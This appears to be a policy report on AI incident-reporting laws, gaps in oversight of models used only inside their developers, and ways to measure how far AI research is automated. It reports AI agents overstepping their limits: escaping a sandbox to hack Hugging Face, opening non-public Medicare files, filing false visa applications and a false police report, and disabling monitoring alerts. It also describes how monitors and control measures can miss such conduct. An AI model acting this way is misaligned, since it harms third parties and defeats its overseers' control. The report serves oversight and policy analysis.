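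The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. A Claude model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

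The instruction probably isn't legally binding. A task force's statement can't create a legal duty without a statute or a rule made under one, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October. The statement includes no penalties and no way to check compliance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, still has to build the system for receiving reports. Companies that signed the White House accord in September made only voluntary promises.

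Ignoring the instruction could still be risky. The same administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June without publishing criteria, so a company might reasonably fear a penalty that isn't in the statement.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering Australian public health data opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

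OpenAI discovered the breach in August while checking for model misbehaviour. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a government agency's general address. The email took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on BBC reporting. Defence Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

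Australian law did not require OpenAI to notify the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notification was voluntary. Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

SB 53 was in force, and its reporting duty isn't limited to harm in California. But nobody was hurt, and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI, so the breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Unless the EU duty applied or some fact is still missing, OpenAI had no legal deadline for reporting the breach.

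### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI agents that were being tested attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They had escaped an isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, and full reports followed on 26 August.

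SB 53 was again the main law that could apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody has reported any deaths or injuries. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk only above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The remaining category of incident is deception. The exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not a test designed to make them deceive their developer. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public accounts don't settle either point.

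If the attack did qualify, it is also unclear when the reporting period began. Counting from 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. If an employee had recognised the attack on 13 July, the deadline might have been 28 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said in its August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

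The 21 July announcement came before either date, but a public announcement isn't the same as a report to the emergency office. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

The next table shows when reports would have been due if both incidents had qualified and each deadline had been in force. The two-day deadline comes from recommendations that California's governor published in November.

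| Deadline | Medicare, discovered between 1 and 31 August | Hugging Face, discovered on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California now) | 16 August to 15 September | 4 August |
| 72 hours (New York from 2027) | 4 August to 3 September | 23 July |
| 2 days (California proposal) | 3 August to 2 September | 22 July |
| What OpenAI did | Emailed Australia on 10 September | Announced it publicly on 21 July |

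For Medicare, a report on 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. It would have missed the two shorter deadlines even if OpenAI had discovered the breach on the last day of August.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes allegations of misleading safety claims and unauthorised access to other people's systems, including the Australian ones. The article doesn't mention a missed SB 53 deadline. The Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct unlawful under other statutes, so a reporting failure could still become part of the case.

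Bonta may have had practical reasons for choosing these claims. He is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties. His choice is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI complied with the reporting law.

The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of such incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks. SB 53 would not have required a report on any of them unless it involved injury, catastrophic harm or the kind of deception described above.

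Another disclosure that Bonta cites comes closer to the statute's definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This would meet the definition if the agents did it by deceiving the company, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and if it materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it raised the risk, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

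OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Late clocks and narrow definitions

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long detection takes, so a developer that rarely checks its agents' logs gets more time after an incident to report it than one that checks them daily. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the Medicare breach, and that time wouldn't have counted toward the deadline even if SB 53 had applied. Anthropic's test model submitted its first visa application in May, but the company didn't find the incidents until late September.

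New York's wording helps a little, because the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion. It doesn't help if nobody looks at the facts, so lawmakers would need to add a separate duty to review agents' activity at set intervals.

A statute should also specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, because a company could otherwise easily claim that it "discovered" an incident only when its lawyers heard about it. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* cites a poll of 200 cybersecurity experts by the security company VikingCloud, in which 48% of security leaders said they had kept at least one material incident from their own leadership within the year, though a vendor's poll is weak evidence.

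The definitions also exclude most near misses. If an agent escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and stops there, the developer learns that its isolation doesn't work. Other developers and the government would want to know this, but SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the agent also deceived the developer.

California's November recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and would cut most deadlines from 15 days to two. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plan, notes that a law passed next year would by default not take effect until January 2028.

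Broader reporting would create more work for the state. If five developers each lost control of agents 80 times a year, the emergency office would receive 400 reports, more than one a day. Most would probably be minor, and officials would need a way to find the serious ones quickly. They would also need a definition of "loss of control". Otherwise, one company might report every agent that opened the wrong file while another reported no such cases.

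Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act uses a different trigger for reporting. A company that shut down a model or cut off a dangerous account would have to report this to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This rule is easier to apply, since a shutdown is easy to recognise. But it could make a company hesitate to take either step, and it would not cover incidents that nobody stopped in time.

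Foreign victims have the least protection. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have owed its report to California, not Australia. The statute lets California pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim. New York's office can share the reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

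Australia now plans its own reporting rule. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The review recommended only that the government consider such a duty, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов'язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. The government plans to introduce its AI bill next year and hasn't settled the deadline. National standards due by the end of 2026 are also supposed to set a proper channel for notices, so that future ones don't go to a general inbox.

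### Why companies hesitate

Companies often don't know at first what happened in an incident, and a hurried report may be wrong. IBM's security experts told Austin that this uncertainty, along with executives' fear of personal liability, makes companies slow to report cyber incidents under US securities rules. International companies also lose time working out which office is responsible. These reasons for delay come from ordinary cyberattacks and apply at least as much to a developer trying to reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents did.

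Another reason is security, because a detailed notice about a software flaw could help other attackers if it leaked before anyone fixed the flaw.

SB 53 largely addresses these two concerns, because the first report can be a few lines long, the developer can amend it, and it is exempt from public records requests. Personal liability is a less convincing reason for delay. Austin cites Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, but a jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and failing to report a felony, which is a better argument for reporting early.

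The fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own count of lost agents and its report about disabled monitoring. Another company's lawyers could conclude that disclosing only what the law requires is safer.

Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Similarly, pilots in the United States can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA. An AI version would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a developer could run dangerous tests and avoid punishment by reporting them afterwards. It would also work better if reporting were compulsory, because companies that disclosed their failures would otherwise look worse than competitors that didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their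 agents.

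## Finding what release review does not reach

The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside SB 53 because of how the law defines an incident. Other definitions leave out whole stages of a model's life cycle. A table with the stages as rows and the laws as columns, filled in from the legal text, shows these gaps.

### Drawing the grid

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a new frontier model. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The company's own engineers aren't a third party, and outside testers' access falls under the exclusion, so the report belongs in the release row and not in an earlier one.

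It also helps to check who receives the information and whether it identifies a model. From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops a model in New York, but the statement identifies only the company, so it does not show which models the company is training.

| Stage | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | EU | US federal schemes | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
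| Training | No filing about the run | Statement identifying the company | Notice that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries; some incidents | Same | General safety framework; serious incidents; the rest is disputed | Voluntary | Exempt |
| Release | Public report | Public report | Model report to the AI Office | Voluntary | Assessment and filing before a public launch |
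| After release | Some incidents | Some incidents | Incidents, updated reports, Commission orders | Voluntary | Duty to stop and report illegal content |
| Release cancelled | Summaries, if the company still uses the model | Same | Disputed | Voluntary | Exempt |

The gaps have different causes. China's rules concern what a service tells the public, so they aren't meant to cover a model that only employees use. The measures in the federal column are voluntary because Trump wanted them to be. California treats a company as a frontier developer from the day it starts training, but doesn't require it to file anything at that point. The bottom row has no rules of its own, probably because legislators thought of models as products to be sold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces most of the gaps to that view, in which a company develops a product and then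 sells it, and the danger comes from customers' use.

### The duties that reach internal use

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly require the agency to agree to a different schedule.

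A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, and the duty to make one comes indirectly, through the company's own framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The company must then follow the framework. None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how many systems they connect it to, or how much the company relies on its output.

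Quarterly summaries can also leave most of a model's internal use before release unreported until after the release. If Larkspur, the fictional developer, starts its training run on 4 January 2027 on the 50,000 chips assumed earlier, training ends around 8 March, twelve weeks before the release. A summary on 31 March would cover about three weeks of internal use. The next one, on 30 June, would arrive four weeks after the release.

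The public sees none of these summaries. All three states exempt them from public records laws and limit which officials can read them. California's annual reports won't cover them. New York's annual report, starting in 2028, and Illinois's, starting in 2029, may include anything the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety, so some of the summaries' content could be published there.

Officials may also have trouble sharing what they read. California and Illinois expressly allow them to pass incident reports to the federal government, but those provisions don't mention internal-use summaries. New York's provision does, so an official there who found something alarming in a summary could send it to CAISI. A California official would want legal advice before doing the same.

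Scott Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53, call the law's approach "trust but verify". For internal use, California mostly has to trust developers' summaries, because SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand the assessments behind them. Illinois will be better able to check these summaries from 2028, because its annual independent audit covers the section of the law that contains the summary requirement, and the auditor gets access to the materials needed to check compliance.

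Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53's special protections for reporting a serious danger cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A research engineer who noticed an agent rewriting its own monitoring code might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

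The EU's AI Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, and internal use doesn't appear to count. But Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act counts "own use" as putting a system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in regular use would therefore be covered, because a company has to connect a model to tools and other systems before the model can do much work.

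That conclusion looks too strong. The Act's definition refers to own use in the Union, so a model that only staff in San Francisco use may fall outside it, though giving the model to engineers in Dublin could change that. The same recital also exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that its research agents qualify for this exemption. The Commission could reply that a developer whose models write its next product can't provide that product without them.

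Even if the Act applies, the AI Office learns less about an internal model than about a released one. Under the code of practice, the detailed model report is due when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The code does not require quarterly reports on internal use. Companies should reassess a model after a material change, such as access to new tools, but each company judges what is material. A company could call each of twelve successive 4% improvements minor, even though together they would raise the model's performance by 60%.

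A power to demand documents doesn't fully close the gap either. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department obtain a developer's code, training data and parameters on request. As Kwon and Casper point out, the department would first have to know which company to ask, and it would have no clue if the company kept the model internal. The Commission's power to request information has a similar weakness, though it can at least start with developers that have given notice of a large training run.

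### Three unreleased models

OpenAI's handling of three models in 2026 shows how these rules work in practice. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, and the US federal government had no general right to information about an unreleased model, which left mainly California and the European Commission. For each model, the Commission should have received notice of the training run if the run passed 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI planned to offer the model in Europe. The Commission would learn from such a notice that a large model exists, but not what the company does with it.

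In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The company was reportedly still using the base model, which comes out of the first and longest stage of training, for further training. Because the model wasn't released, OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report, which would have included a summary of the risk assessments.

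California was entitled to a summary only if OpenAI had assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally. Tests of whether customers could use the model safely might not count. An assessment of the risk from further training might not count either, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, while the summaries cover only "use".

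The Commission's power to ask about a model depends on which training run the model came from. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a company builds on one large training run as the same model. If GPT-6.1 Astra shared a base with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra on the European market, the Commission could have asked about both. SB 53 doesn't require a public report to name the base a model came from, so a later release could reuse a shelved model's base without Californians learning of it.

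OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, worked to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access.

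Neither the pause nor the restart by itself required OpenAI to notify California. The failures would have counted as a critical safety incident only if someone had been hurt or the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the use "limited", which suggests it might not have considered the use extensive enough for the review that its framework must describe. At most, OpenAI probably had to give the state a passage in a quarterly summary, which could have arrived weeks after the company published its own account on 20 July. It would have had to send the Commission an incident report only if the failures were serious by the code's standard, as a major cybersecurity breach would be.

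On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, TNW reported. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Under SB 53, publishing a model's output doesn't count as deploying the model, because no third party can use the model itself. The same reasoning applies in Europe, where putting the manuscripts online didn't place the model on the market.

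Mathematicians could therefore judge the proofs in detail, but no law required OpenAI to publish the model's training compute, its safety tests or what else it was used for. If OpenAI had assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, California could expect a summary, but the law doesn't list mathematical skill among its dangers. A regulator would probably care more about whether the model was also writing OpenAI's training code, and California had no clear right to that information.

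### Why internal use can be riskier

Some dangers are still greater after release than during internal use. A criminal who wants help making a pathogen needs access to a model, and before release the people with access are mainly employees, who are few and known to the company. Internal use is more worrying when the danger is that a model will act badly on its own or that a foreign intelligence service will steal it.

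Employees usually get the strongest version of a model first, often with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which they train to comply with any request because refusals interfere with the research. An employee may also be able to change a model's standing instructions, by mistake or on purpose, in ways that a customer can't.

Internal research agents also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot. They may be able to edit code, launch training runs on the developer's servers and direct other AI systems. If such an agent makes a subtle error in the program that scores a new model's answers, training rewards the wrong behaviour, and the flaw passes into a model that didn't exist when anyone last ran a safety test. If that model writes the next scoring program, the error may spread further. Testers might still catch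 the flaw before release, but by then the company may have relied on the model for months.

There is little evidence of how often such things happen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues for the research organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges a significant lack of information about how companies use their models internally. It suggests that some existing laws could in theory be read to cover internal use, but cites experts who see a potential loophole. Most of what outsiders have learned since comes from companies' own disclosures, which can't give a reliable rate. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* did acknowledge that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

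### The case against wider reporting

Developers have good reasons to resist telling governments more about unreleased models. A detailed filing could reveal to a competitor a training method worth billions of dollars, or show a foreign intelligence service which model to steal. State agencies get hacked, and an emergency office wasn't set up to guard this kind of secret.

Kwon and Casper reply that other regulators handle similar secrets. American nuclear inspectors work inside power plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before they test on people. The comparison is fair, but only to a point, because those agencies have had decades to build up expert staff and secure procedures. An agency without them should probably read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Illinois lets developers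 require this of their auditors.

Unfinished work is harder to report on. A laboratory may have dozens of experimental versions and discard most of them within days. If each one needed a filing, researchers would spend time describing models that no longer exist, and might avoid useful experiments. Kwon and Casper concede that a rule drawn too widely could burden legitimate research. This is a good argument against reporting every version, but a much weaker one against reporting a model that hundreds of employees rely on, especially as the company would have to assess a comparable model before releasing it.

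Companies also say their own controls work, and the case of the long-horizon model partly supports this claim. OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped using the model and rebuilt its safeguards without being ordered to. But its evaluations before internal use had missed the failures, and the company alone decided when the model was safe enough to use again. Developers are also racing each other, and a company that pauses its best research model delays its own next release. OpenAI chose to publish what went wrong, but in most cases another company could legally restart its model the day after similar failures and tell no one.

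## Measuring how far AI research is automated

To monitor research inside AI companies, a government has to decide which figures to ask for. Existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't name any indicators, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). The paper's 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Three others, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic, work for companies that would have to report.

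### The argument for reporting

The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The early computer scientist I. J. Good used the term in 1964, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Chan, Winter and colleagues think software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

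OpenAI's automated workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model working on a research task of up to eight hours produces about 500,000 tokens. The estimate has a stated margin of error of ten times in either direction, and is based on the assumption that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, since ideas get harder to find. The authors model this as

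dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it keeps rising if λ is larger than β. This is the same as saying that the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r, exceeds 1.

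Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

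The evidence for that result is thin. In two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some gains that seem to come from research may have come from the chips. And the calculation assumes full automation, with no shortage of computing power or data.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite this work for their view that productivity gains haven't reached the necessary level but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate would need data that only the companies have, on how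 they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

The authors therefore want governments to consider standardised reporting to both officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover what limits progress, how much of the research AI does, how fast models improve, and how people oversee the AI systems involved, including how a company decides to use a model more widely in its own research. The authors would apply the strictest rules to companies whose models are best at AI research, whereas the state laws use compute thresholds.

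### What to ask for

The most detailed list of indicators comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who propose 14. They consider four of them promising for confidential reports to governments:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment
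- how the company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal agents and customers
- computing costs as a share of all research spending

The fourth measure is simple to calculate from a company's accounts but hard to interpret. If computing costs rise from 70% to 80% of the company's research budget, agents may be replacing staff, or chips may have become more expensive.

Most of these indicators show automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step. A company might automate nearly everything but still depend on people to choose the direction of research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the figures.

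An overall percentage can also hide a major change in a small part of the research. If choosing training data makes up 2% of a company's research, handing it entirely to agents raises the company-wide figure by at most two percentage points, even if nobody reads the results before they change the next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the level of automation separately for each category of task.

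*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises two other objections to the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Neither company has said at what value it would limit automation, and none of the figures measures whether staff still understand the work. A researcher who approves forty changes a day may count as overseeing them even if they can't explain any of them.

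### What the companies' figures mean

By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This share is a poor measure of how much faster the work went. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of little value.

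Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to what a regulator would want. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% was at AL3 or AL4. None of the work measured was at AL5.

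Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The line between AL3 and AL4 also depends on what counts as close direction, so a company that wanted a lower figure could have staff write longer instructions.

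A more basic objection, from a comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that measuring AI's share of the work doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents run a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share goes up, but the experiments that people already wanted may take as long as before.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction.

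The figure also leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeed at 70% of their tasks and need help with 55% of those successes, they complete 31.5% of all tasks alone. A regulator should ask for the share of all tasks completed alone, along with a rule on what counts as help, since one company might count a single clarifying message and another might not.

Anthropic's monitoring passes very few of its AI agents' transcripts to people. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. One automated system checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, for further automated review and passed about 50 a week to people. People therefore saw roughly one transcript in every one to two million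 through this channel, though they may have seen many more in their ordinary work.

### Outside tests

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the papers.

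Two cases can't establish a success rate. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) also reports that the researchers had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement was imminent, and that they conceded there is no "unbiased" way to run such a study. Still, the agents could build the experiments but couldn't turn them into research that an expert would accept, and measuring the share of code doesn't separate these two abilities.

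Newer models may do better, but some evidence suggests they have the same gap. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it sets for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of model capabilities.

The best-known outside measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan, Winter and colleagues use this measure to forecast that, if the faster trend continues, AI systems will by mid-2028 complete research projects that take experts several months.

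The forecast depends heavily on which trend continues. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Doubling every three months would bring that to about 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or four working years. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 230 hours, or six working weeks. The forecast of "several months" falls between the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR couldn't measure much beyond 16 hours without new tasks. The forecast therefore extrapolates beyond the measured range. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks of that length would still need someone to find its failures.

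### Computing power and overall pace

The share of research computing power used by AI agents is harder to fake than most of these figures, because data centres keep records of computing use. The company still decides how to label each job, though, and could record an agent's experiments as ordinary testing. Anthropic has reported that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. A regulator should ask for figures covering the whole quarter, since a company could otherwise report only its most favourable week.

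Governments would most like to know how much faster models are improving. A METR review published in November 2026, based on internal data and interviews, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated the pace at about 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, and thought AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

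Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Staff had reported being about four times as productive, so the gain would have to be about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a gain of about fivefold would be enough.

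If progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, a fourfold productivity gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that staff surveys like Anthropic's rarely give well-calibrated answers.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more by September, so part of the difference from METR's figure may be a real change since the spring. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published review. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own work.

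The choice of baseline can change the result even more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had accelerated by the time of Mythos Preview. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. METR's baseline was already a fast period, since progress on Epoch's index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A reporting rule should therefore fix the baseline and the tests in advance.

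| Measure | How a company could distort it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Have agents write long programs of little value | A reviewer with access to the code |
| Share of research led by AI | Describe more work as closely directed | People who rate a random sample of records themselves |
| Need for human help | Leave out failures or choose easy tasks | A reviewer with the agents' full logs |
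| Length of tasks completed | Train the model on similar tasks | Outside testers who keep their tasks secret |
| Computing power used by AI researchers | Label agents' work as something else | An auditor who compares job logs with data centre records |
| Overall pace | Choose the baseline or leave out unreleased models | Outside testers with access to unreleased models |

A company seeking investors may want these figures to look high, but it has a reason to make them look low once high figures can trigger restrictions.

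### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) for the unchanged part and f / s for the faster part. The speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. If AI speeds up only 26% of the work (f = 0.26), the whole project can go at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times faster, even if AI does its share instantly, because the remaining 74% takes as long as before.

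Anthropic's 26% can't be used as f in the formula, because f is a share of the time the work would take without AI, and the 26% comes from rating work that Anthropic did with AI. Using it as f would give a maximum speed-up of 35%, but the real speed-up could be much larger. Suppose the 26% were a share of today's working time, and AI did that part ten times faster. If today's total is 1 unit of time, that part would have taken 2.6 units without AI, and the rest 0.74. AI would then have made the research about 3.3 times as fast, and f would be 0.78.

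AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. At least 64% of Anthropic's work is at AL3, where people and AI collaborate. If that work goes 1.5 times faster, the 26% that AI leads goes ten times faster, and the last 10% doesn't change, the work overall goes about 1.8 times faster, even if these percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI. That is close to METR's estimate, even though AI leads only about a quarter of the work. But a person still has to supervise the work that AI leads, which limits how large s can be.

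The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks and doesn't account for better ideas, new kinds of experiments or mistakes that someone has to fix months later. It also leaves out whether the company has enough chips to run ten times as many experiments. It describes a single speed-up, but a better model can raise both f and s for the next one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models this feedback and adds an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

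### A one-page quarterly report

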